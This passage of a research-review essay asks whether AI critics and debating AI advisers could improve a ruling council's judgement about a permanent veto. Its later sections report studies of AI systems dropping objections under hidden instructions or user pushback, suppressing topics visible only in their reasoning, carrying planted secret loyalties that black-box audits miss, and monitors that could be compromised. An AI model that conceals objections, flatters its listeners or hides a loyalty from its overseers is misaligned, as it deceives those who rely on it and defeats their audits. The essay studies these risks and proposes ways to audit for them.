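Neither form of AI dissent seems to have given juniors much more power. About 80% of final decisions across the whole experiment matched what the seniors wanted. The researchers don't break this figure down by condition, so the AI may have changed a few decisions, but they write that most groups still settled on the seniors' preference. One junior said that the AI's counterarguments "made me see the seniors' point of view again".

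This result resembles what Thomson described. The AI's counterarguments left the juniors happier with decisions that the seniors still mostly controlled. That doesn't prove harm, because neither option was correct and the juniors preferred theirs only because the researchers had steered them towards it. But if the council surveyed its staff after a hearing and found that they were pleased with the AI critic, the survey wouldn't show whether the critic had any influence.

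These results also rest on very few people, with only twelve juniors in each AI condition. The twelve groups in the 2025 paper are probably the same ones that heard only counterarguments in the 2026 paper, because the design and tasks match and the juniors' average safety score with the AI is 4.08 in both, with the same spread. If they are the same groups, the later paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. GPT-4o is also an old model now. A newer one might argue better, but that wouldn't help much with seniors who dismissed the critic simply because it was an AI.

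### An AI that helps groups find the right answer

A larger experiment found that AI help did change decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which they had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others couldn't. In a third of the groups, each member had a private AI assistant. Another third shared one assistant per group, and the rest had none. The assistant didn't know who the best candidate was. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

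Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With either kind of assistant, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did. Groups with a shared assistant also revealed an average of 2.3 of their six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the devil's advocate, because the researchers didn't test it separately from the summaries and the encouragement. The summaries reached nearly everyone. The devil's advocate reached 76% of the people who shared an assistant and 56% of those who had their own, yet both arrangements did equally well. This comparison gives no sign that the devil's advocate helped, though it doesn't rule out a benefit.

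The study counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last member to join a majority that was already right. That is useful when, as in this study, there is a right answer and a bonus for agreeing on it. It isn't clear that a council about to give itself a permanent veto needs help reaching unanimity.

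Chun-Wei Chiang, one of the researchers, had worked on a 2024 experiment that is closer to the council's situation in one respect, because groups received advice from one AI model while another played devil's advocate. The researchers found some evidence that groups used the advice more appropriately when the critic attacked the AI's recommendation. The council's AI adviser helped draft the veto clause, so its advice should be among the first things a critic examines.

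### Could an AI critic count as authentic?

An AI told to oppose whatever the group favours looks like a pure form of devil's advocate, since its listeners know it would switch sides if they did. Seniors in the 2026 experiment told the researchers that the AI was less credible because its position shifted with the group's consensus. Nemeth thinks dissenters are effective partly because they keep to their position, which this AI did not do.

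The council could instead ask an AI system for its honest assessment of the veto, leaving it free to approve. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system believes anything, but its answer would have some of the features that seem to matter in a human dissenter. Nobody would have told it which side to take, and it could drop an objection if the council answered it well. A critic assigned to object will object to good and bad clauses alike, so the council learns only from the content of its objections. If a system that often approves clauses objects to this one, the objection itself is a reason to look again.

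It is an open question whether people would respond to such a system as they do to a sincere human, because the AI critics in both the Korean experiments and the hiring experiment were instructed to challenge the consensus. An AI that is free to agree may also be sycophantic, so the council could use one system that gives its own assessment and another that must object.

An AI critic can make it easier for people to disagree with a group, even if its own dissent isn't sincere. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger can free other people to disagree even when the challenger is wrong. A junior in the 2026 experiment said that because the AI was also dissenting, she felt she "wasn't the only one who stood out from the group". An AI critic might do the same for a council member with private doubts, as Roberts hopes her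 system will for nervous employees.

Passing on a real person's objection is a different case, because somebody believes it. *conviction by proxy*, a blog essay about running meetings, argues that people become defensive when they think an objection is insincere, so they should react better to a real doubt from an anonymous colleague than to a staged one. Its author admits that this is an assumption. Lee and colleagues' experiment didn't test it, because the seniors didn't know that some of the AI's messages came from a person and took that person's real dissent for the AI's own.

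The council could instead label such messages as coming from an unnamed member of staff. That wouldn't have protected the junior in a group of four, because the seniors would have guessed who it was, but it could work in an organisation with hundreds of employees. The employees would also have to trust the people who run the system. In the version that Lee and colleagues built, a database stores the private messages before the AI rewrites them. A council that controlled such a database could find out who objected.

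### From hiring decisions to moral ones

Some of the council's questions resemble a hiring task, because its members may know different things about how permanent vetoes have worked and will judge better if they share what they know. The hidden-profile experiments give fairly good reason to expect that real disagreement would help members share it, and weaker reason to expect that an AI facilitator would.

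Whether the council is entitled to a permanent veto is a different kind of question, because no missing fact will settle it. Córdova and colleagues say they don't know whether their facilitator would help with questions that have no correct answer. Nemeth's compensation case comes closest to such a question, since what an injured person deserves is partly a moral matter. Researchers can still measure how people reason about these questions, for example by checking whether they consider both sides. But balance is a poor measure of moral reasoning when one side is clearly wrong. Someone who lists as many points for slavery as against it hasn't reasoned better than someone who lists only objections.

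The participants also had little to lose by changing their minds. Nemeth's participants didn't have to pay the injured person, and Lee's seniors could at most withhold a bonus worth a few dollars from a junior. The council would be giving up permanent power. People who become defensive towards a devil's advocate over somebody else's money may be much more defensive about their own power, though that is a guess.

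Time is another difference. Lee's groups talked for 20 minutes per task, and half of Córdova's finished in under eight minutes. Most participants were strangers who would never meet again. Experiments this short can't detect the slow domestication that Thomson described among colleagues, or the opposite effect, in which a listener rejects an argument at first and accepts it a month later.

A closer test would let groups write a rule that benefits themselves at the expense of people who aren't in the room. Each group could receive a sum of money and decide how much to keep and how much to leave for strangers. Some groups would have no critic, some would have an AI told to object, some would have an AI free to approve, and some would hear from one of the strangers. Researchers could compare how much each group kept.

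## Whether opposing AI advisers help people judge contested questions

In an AI debate, the advisers argue with each other, whereas the AI critics in the group experiments argued only with people. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one side and the judge questions it. They often pick the consultant's side at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

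Debate did well in some early trials, which are now mainly of historical interest. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, asked judges about a text that only the debaters could read, and debate beat consultancy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report that non-experts in the 2024 trial got up to 88% of the answers right. But the debaters in these trials could reveal what was in the hidden text. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that on tasks without a hidden text, AI judges didn't consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. The council can read its own charter, so its position is closer to that of Kenton's judges.

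### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges who already had opinions, so they screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge said whether a claim about the disease was true and how confident they were. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, or one copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The judge could question the AI systems, which had sources to cite, and then answered again. The study ran 448 sessions of each kind.

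| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. The paper emphasises that mainstream judges benefited most, as they were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this gap was larger for them because the consultant made them less accurate. For sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

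Consultants who argued for the wrong answer often persuaded judges. Judges who had the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it, and those who had already made a mistake kept their answer about four times in five when the consultant defended it. The council could easily be misled in the same way, since its only AI adviser has already endorsed the veto clause.

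Judges were overconfident after both procedures, but less so after debate. The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and averages over all the answers, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges who had questioned a consultant.

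Debate was least able to correct judges who started out confident in a wrong answer. It corrected 33.3% of them, compared with 61.5% of those who started with a wrong answer but had low confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident judges, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. Council members who have spent months on a charter will probably be confident too.

### People and AI systems as judges

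Carro and colleagues chose questions on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote pairs of specific statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first said what they believed about a development in general, for example whether anyone has built a working quantum computer. They then chose between the two statements in a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about them, and chose again.

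Among the 92 people in this version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised average confidence less, from 58 to 68.

The improvement is encouraging but modest, since guessing would get half the answers right. People who started with a false general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, a large gain that still left them wrong more often than right. With so few participants, the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

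Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help. When small groups did so in another version, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The researchers also sorted people who had read the same debate into hypothetical groups of three and calculated their majority votes. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. The council would lose little by having its members vote privately as soon as the debate ends, before the most forceful members can persuade the others.

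Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges, which the researchers chose to be weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

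A ruler who would rather not sit through the arguments might have them judged by an AI that shares his outlook, which is roughly what the researchers created when they gave a model a belief to hold. If the council told its AI judge that strong guardians are the best protection against demagogues, the debate might leave that belief unchanged or even strengthen it, and the verdict would simply repeat the council's opinion. Using more copies of the same judge may not help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

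The evidence against AI judges isn't conclusive. Carro and colleagues told the models to take a point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, and they acknowledge that some models may just have been following the instruction to take a point of view. Rahman and colleagues got much better results from AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. An AI judge may therefore be better than a person on some questions, but a council would need to test its own judge before relying on it, and it is hard to see how it could do that for moral questions.

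### The missing answer key

Both trials with human judges tested only questions with known answers. Rahman's claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. Carro's team took true statements from reliable sources such as NASA and wrote false ones to match, though no specialist verified them. The team left out questions without a known answer because a debate could change people's minds about them without improving their judgement. Research on training AI systems through debate has the same limitation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instructs an AI judge to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

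In these trials, "controversial" therefore means that people disagree about a fact. Researchers have no agreed way to mark a judge's answer right or wrong on a moral question such as whether five people may bind every later generation.

Debate could still correct factual and logical errors in a moral argument, as in the advisers' dispute over the republic's constitution. But in the factual trials, the honest side may have had an advantage that it would lack in a purely moral dispute. Rahman's debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence, which tends to favour the true answer, whereas no source can show how much the freedom of later generations matters.

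### Debaters with leanings of their own

Two trials used moral questions, but with AI judges or no judge. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its leaning. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. This method shows that a model answers consistently, but not that it believes anything, and the researchers call it relatively weak.

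The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their own leanings, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they leaned towards. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without information about the debaters' leanings, it usually rated arguments against a debater's own leaning as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and to attack the opponent more.

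If models do argue more persuasively for the side they lean towards, two copies of one model are unevenly matched when they debate. Irving and colleagues expected that training a debater against copies of itself would keep the two sides equally strong, but both copies share the same leaning. If the council's adviser leans towards the veto, the copy defending it would have an advantage over the copy attacking it, and the council might take the defender's victory as a sign that the veto is sound.

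The result could also come from the judge's own leaning, which the researchers didn't measure. The judge ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters and the arguments in both orders, and chose the same side about 85% of the time on average. If the judge leaned the same way as the debaters, which is likely for models with similar training, debaters would win more often on their preferred side even if they argued no better for it. That would also explain how the losing arguments could get higher marks for quality. In that case, using evenly matched debaters would not remove the bias, because it comes from the judge.

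To guard against both problems, the council could use models from different developers, have each argue both sides in separate debates, and check whether one side keeps winning regardless of which model argues it. A side that keeps winning might have the better case, or the models or the judge might have favoured it from the start. The advisers should submit their arguments at the same time, because Carro and colleagues found that when debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing.

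In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas without assigning them sides. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and were the ones that had most divided its users. The models said who was to blame, read each other's reasons, and continued until they agreed or had completed four rounds. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which changed its own in 28.2%. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily went along with what others had already said. A council that lets two advisers talk until they agree may therefore get the view of the one that changes its verdict less often, or of whichever spoke first.

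### Whether two strong persuaders cancel out

Any adviser the council uses is likely to be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 online text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and the debaters could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to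 a human persuader.

Much of the AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed them down and held their messages to human length, they made about 12 and did no better than elite debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

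An opponent who can point out a false claim might change this, but Hackenburg and colleagues gave each listener only one persuader. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) came closer to a debate by putting people in a conversation with one AI agent that tried to persuade them and another that could raise counter-arguments. Its title suggests a danger for the council, that listeners may follow an opponent who gives in. An AI critic that objects to the veto and then announces that the defender has persuaded it could win more support for the clause than a defender speaking alone.

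The trials with answer keys suggest that opposing advisers partly cancel out each other's influence. In Rahman's trial, 24–28% of answers changed after debate, compared with 35–38% after consultancy. In Carro's 2026 trial, 25% of people switched after debate and 42.5% after consultancy. The switches after debate were also more often toward the correct answer. On factual questions, opposition seems to remove some of the persuasion unrelated to truth. Nobody has shown that the remaining influence would favour the better answer on a moral question, and it might just reflect what the judge already thought.

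Hearing both sides could also make people more extreme. Carro and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and each side reported becoming more convinced of its view. Rahman's mainstream and sceptical judges didn't divide this way, and both groups became more accurate. But they were assessing factual claims, while views on the death penalty are partly moral, as views on the veto would be.

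The result would suit the council even if the two advisers moved its members equally far in opposite directions, because the members would end where they began, in favour of the veto. An unequal contest would be worse. In Hackenburg's trial, the AI systems with no limits moved listeners 4.2 points further than the slowed ones. If opposing effects add up, which nobody has tested, a council that let the defender write at length but restricted the critic to short replies would give the defender an advantage of about that size. The rules should therefore set the same length limits for both advisers and have someone check their factual claims before the members read them.

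Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides have equal access to AI systems, the companies supplying them could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The council would both supply the AI advisers and be the audience for their arguments.

Persuasion also fades: when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Members won over by the critic or the defender during the debate may therefore have drifted back by the time the council votes. A member who still opposes the veto months later gives the council better evidence than one who opposed it only on the day of the debate.

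### A trial for moral questions

Researchers could test debate on a moral question without knowing the right answer. The previous section suggested letting groups write a rule that benefits them at other people's expense. A debate trial could instead give everyone the same rule and vary who benefits. Suppose participants read a proposal to give a small committee a permanent veto over how a larger group spends real money. A coin toss decides whether each person will sit on the committee or be subject to its veto. Some people get no adviser, some get one AI adviser arguing for or against the veto, and some get two opposing advisers. Everyone then says whether the rule is fair.

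Because the coin toss assigns the roles, the two groups should hold much the same values on average. If committee members approve of the veto more often than outsiders do, the likely reason is that they benefit from it. The advisers would succeed if they narrowed this gap. In a made-up example, 70% of committee members and 30% of outsiders might approve without any adviser, a gap of 40 points. If a single adviser raises the figures to 85% and 45%, the gap is still 40 points, so the adviser has persuaded people without making them less self-serving. If debate changes the figures to 50% and 35%, the gap shrinks to 15 points and self-interest has less influence on the verdict.

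A smaller gap could mean better judgement, or it could mean that the advisers had talked the outsiders into accepting an unfair rule. Researchers could therefore plant flaws in the arguments, such as a false historical claim, a conclusion that doesn't follow, or a principle that the participant had rejected in an earlier questionnaire. They could then count how many flaws judges caught with one adviser and with two, even though the moral question itself has no answer key. Researchers should ask for the verdict again some months later to see how much of the change was temporary. Each model should argue each side equally often, so that its leanings don't favour one side.

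The real council's members already have the power, so a coin toss can't decide who sits on it. But they could give the transcript of their debate to people who would live under the charter and ask for their verdicts in private. If the council still approves of the veto and most of those readers reject it, the members should suspect that their own interest in the clause decided the matter rather than the debate.

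## Whether AI-simulated dissent can be sanitized without anyone noticing

Sanitized dissent is criticism that looks complete but omits the objections most threatening to the listener, or states them only weakly. People who read the transcript of a debate can judge only the objections in it, so if the critic left some out, the council could get honest verdicts from outside readers and still not hear the strongest case against the veto. The council would notice if the critic refused to answer, but nothing in twelve fluent pages would show that two objections were missing.

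An objection can disappear at several points between the text a model learns from and the page a ruler reads. Most of these losses can be unintentional.

| Where the objection disappears | What happens | Does it need intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model has seen few good statements of the objection | No |
| Safety training | The model declines to argue a position, or argues it feebly | No, though a developer can choose which positions |
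| Instructions and documents | Someone tells the critic to avoid a subject, or gives it one-sided papers | An order to avoid a subject does; one-sided papers may be an accident |
| Personas | The designer leaves out a group, or the model makes its members too alike | No |
| Sycophancy | The critic gives up an objection when the listener argues back | No |
| Summary | The objection is in the full record but not in the pages the ruler reads | No |
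| Secret loyalty | Someone has trained the model to protect a person or group | Yes, by definition |

### Gaps from training

Language models learn to argue from the text their developers collect, so they will probably state a widely published objection better than one voiced mostly in private or in a language with little written material. In 2023 Atari and colleagues compared models' responses to moral dilemmas with those of people in more than 60 countries. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models systematically anglicized their responses. A council that rules the whole world might therefore hear what a critic in London would say about its veto and miss what would trouble people in Lagos or Jakarta.

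Using several models helps only where they differ. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine leading models to pick a side on contested American issues, using neutral wording and repeating each question. On 21 of the 107 issues, every model that took the full test chose one side at least 95% of the time. All of them always agreed that AI is beneficial for society. If the charter puts AI systems in charge of the police or the courts, critics built on these models may not question it. On other issues, such as the ethics of drone warfare, the models varied a lot, so a second developer's model could supply what the first left out. A model that always favours one side may also be able to argue the other competently when told to.

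Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, can remove a position more completely. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to get open models to debate in *InspireDebate*, the models refused to argue, which the researchers attributed to safety training. They solved the problem by training on debate examples written by GPT-4o, so their debater may have picked up GPT-4o's omissions instead.

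*POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that models will argue for, found that most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that are right-wing on economics and otherwise liberal, which include libertarian ones. In the council's hearing, a model that won't defend authoritarian positions would make a poor advocate for the veto, which might even help the critic. But the critic could also lose the libertarian objection that no five people should have such power over everyone else's choices and property. A council that trained its own model could choose which views the model won't argue for.

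Anyone reading an AI's answers can see an outright refusal. In Triedman and Shmatikov's test, for example, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time. A half-hearted argument is harder to spot, because the council would have to know how good the argument could have been.

### Instructions, documents and personas

The organisation that runs a model can put instructions in front of every conversation, and the person reading the answers usually can't see them. An aide could use such instructions to tell the critic not to dwell on constitutional questions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested how six models respond to similar instructions, using 100 mildly questionable requests, each with a second version that told the model to keep concerns about values out of its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted this instruction on 25 of the 100 requests, usually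 by doing the task while openly objecting. GPT-5 resisted on 21, usually by refusing. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted once, and DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 never did.

Without the instruction, Llama had rejected the questionable premise in 77 requests and DeepSeek-R1 in 57. The single instruction stopped both from objecting openly, and someone who saw only the answers given under it would usually have had no sign that anything was missing. These figures depend on the six models' judgements of each other's answers. The judgements agreed well on which models had resisted the instruction, but much less on how to label the answers given without it. None of the requests concerned a government's powers, so the rates could be quite different for a critic of the veto.

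Someone with a copy of the model may be able to sanitize its dissent without a written instruction. Llama's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Jalal-Kamali raised the rate of one of the behaviours under study from 0% to 86% by altering Llama's internal activity. Reading every instruction to the critic would not reveal such a change.

The documents a critic reads can also change the positions it takes. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models short arguments for one side of 30 disputed questions. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to 10% of the questions without the arguments and to 43% with them. Most answers across the experiment didn't change. Arguments on unrelated subjects had less effect, so the models seem to have responded to the arguments' content.

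In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) found similar shifts in four older models. One of the statements on which the models changed their answers most easily was that a civilised society must always have some people who command and others who obey. An aide who briefs the critic with the council's own papers might unintentionally weaken the critic's objections to hierarchy.

The designer of a simulated panel can lose objections by leaving a group out, as Zohny warned. A group that is included may still show less internal disagreement than it really has. The evidence on this comes from book reviews, not moral questions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared reviews by people with reviews by five models. The people's ratings had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.30. The models' ranged from 0.35 to 0.86 by default, and from 0.69 to 0.98 in a condition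 that appears to have used personas. Personas seem to restore only some of the variety. A simulated crowd of the council's subjects might be missing its angriest members.

Researchers disagree about how well personas represent people. Triedman and Shmatikov cite Park and colleagues (2024), whose simulated people answered questions much like real people with the same demographics. They also cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who found that models' answers varied with small changes in question format. A model that matched a culture's views on some issues didn't reliably match them on others.

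### Objections that the critic gives up

A critic may state an objection clearly and then abandon it when a council member argues back. Nogueira and colleagues ran five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese between 13 AI assistants and a simulated user, on 38 topics that included the death penalty and free will. The user took one side in some conversations and the opposite side in others. When asked for its opinion, the median assistant agreed with the user's side, whichever it was, on 50% of topics. When the user kept arguing without ever asking for an opinion, that figure rose to 79%.

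In one of these conversations, about abortion, Claude Opus 4.6 told the user, "I'll stop playing devil's advocate," and added that continuing would be dishonest. Assistants often gave way to users on both sides of the same topic, who can't both have had the better argument, though this user may have. Nogueira and colleagues also cite Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models reversed their evaluations when a user pushed back, even though they judged correctly when they saw both arguments together.

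The assistants in this experiment had no instructions to keep opposing the user, and a critic with such instructions might take longer to concede. The council could reduce the problem by having the critic list all its objections before any member replies, and by keeping that list no matter what the critic later concedes.

### What reaches the ruler's desk

Council members will probably read a summary of the hearing, not the full record. Even an honest summary must leave out most of the material, and an aide who wants to please the members will know which parts to cut.

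An audit of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shows its reasoning before it answers, suggests how such cuts might look. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article, and asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each. It returned an error or a blank reply for only 12. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained key words from the question but the answer contained none of them, so a count of errors and blank replies would have missed these cases. They mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. Neither problem occurred on 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

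The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared the two models' answers. On questions about specific events, R1's answers tended to use words such as "oversight", "participation" and "media" less often. This part of the audit is less convincing, because R1's answers also used neutral words such as "objective" and "analysis" less often. That might be because a model that receives reasoning tends to comment on it. Counting words also can't distinguish an evasive answer from one that makes the same point in other words.

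Comparing reasoning with answers works only when there is reasoning to read. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a version of R1 sometimes ended its reasoning as soon as it began, both before refusals and before some longer answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, GPT-5 answered but withheld its reasoning on 99 of 100 requests that pressed for it. Visible reasoning can also be incomplete. Jalal-Kamali cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that when a hint affected a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint less than half the time.

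A summary is easier to check than a model's reasoning, provided that someone keeps the critic's full output and lets outsiders compare the two.

### Secret loyalty

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a model's hidden bias towards someone as a secret loyalty only if somebody caused it on purpose and hasn't disclosed it. Forethought's earlier report on coups, from 2025, compares a secretly loyal system to a human spy. Officials or foreign adversaries could install a secret loyalty, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on without any other human knowing.

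Who is deceived depends on who made the critic loyal. If all five members arranged it, they know that the critic won't seriously challenge them, and only the public is deceived. If one member arranged it, the critic might attack the veto vigorously but never mention a clause that would let her take over the council. The company that built the model could deceive all five members.

Something similar may already have happened. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A critic that did this would tend to favour that person. The behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone intended it, so it may not meet the definition of a secret loyalty.

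Audits for hidden objectives have had mixed results. Marks and colleagues had some teams train models with hidden objectives and others try to find them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examined a model's internal workings could recover the objective, but asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues have since built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties (*AuditBench*, 2026). The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked, and success in finding them varied greatly with how the researchers had trained them in.

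Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to be secretly loyal to one politician, favouring that politician in narrow circumstances and behaving normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. They then tried five ways of drawing it out without looking inside the model. All five failed when the auditors didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditors knew the politician, the best result was 17%.

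Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated how concerning random samples of the data were. When one example in eight was planted, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three examples with the highest rating was. Lamerton and Roger note that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation, but warn that a more skilled attacker might write training data that escapes notice. Their samples were small, and they didn't examine the models' internal workings, which might have revealed more.

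Unlike most of these auditors, the people under the council can guess whom the critic would serve. In the experiment, that knowledge helped only a little. Access to the training data would help more, but the council controls it.

A broader loyalty could be harder to find. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model that needs no trigger and pursues a hidden goal all the time, using everything it understands about its situation. Robust monitoring could restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, but someone with access to the training process could compromise the monitor too. Monitoring is also less useful against a dishonest AI critic than against a dishonest AI soldier, because the critic only has to leave something out.

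### Measuring how many views get through

Someone who can't inspect how the critic works internally can still check which objections it raises, without knowing why any are missing. Researchers have begun to measure something close to this, called Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark with 60 questions, which groups people's own written opinions on each question into clusters. An answer covers a cluster if it represents the opinions there well enough to reach a set threshold, and its score is the share of clusters it covers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) mentions another benchmark, PluralEval, which takes its opinions from natural discussions among crowds of people.

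A neutral tone is a poor indicator of coverage. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality. A calm, moderate critique of the veto could easily leave out more than an angry one.

Coverage can also mislead, because a critic could reach full coverage by listing hundreds of objections, most of them silly, and bury the important ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that people hold or find defensible. Low validity would reveal such a list, although an objection that nobody else thought of isn't necessarily bad.

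### An audit of the council's critic

Suppose independent readers list 40 objections to the draft charter (the numbers here are invented). Before testing the council's AI critic, the auditors mark the 12 objections that would reduce the council's power if accepted, such as that the veto has no expiry date or that no court can try the council's members. The other 28 concern matters such as unclear wording and missing deadlines. Without seeing the list, the critic raises 30 of the 40 objections, or 75%.

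| Objections | On the list | AI critic raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that leave the council's power alone | 28 | 27 | 96% |
| Those that would reduce it | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 75% |

An audit that reported only the overall figure would have passed this critic, even though nine of the ten missing objections are about power. If the critic had missed ten objections at random, the chance of at least nine being about power would have been roughly 1 in 136,000.

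Even a gap this large doesn't prove that anyone sanitized the critic on purpose. The critic may have learned from text in which people seldom discuss how to limit a group like this one. The auditors could check by giving it the same charter under a different ruling group's name. If it then raises ten of the twelve objections about power, it can produce them but leaves them out for this council. If it raises only three again, the more likely cause is a general gap in its training.

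Lamerton and Roger made this kind of comparison by replacing the politician their model served with four others. Auditors who knew both the politician and the trigger got the model to show the behaviour in 18% of attempts, compared with 4–8% for the other four. The comparison could fail if the critic recognised the council's charter despite the new name.

Someone also has to decide what counts as raising an objection. The critic might write that "some may wish to clarify the duration of the veto" when the original objection was that no one should ever hold such a power. A lenient judge would count that as a match. It would be safer to ask the people who wrote the list whether they recognise their objections in the critic's version and whether it is as strong as theirs.

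### What spot checks miss

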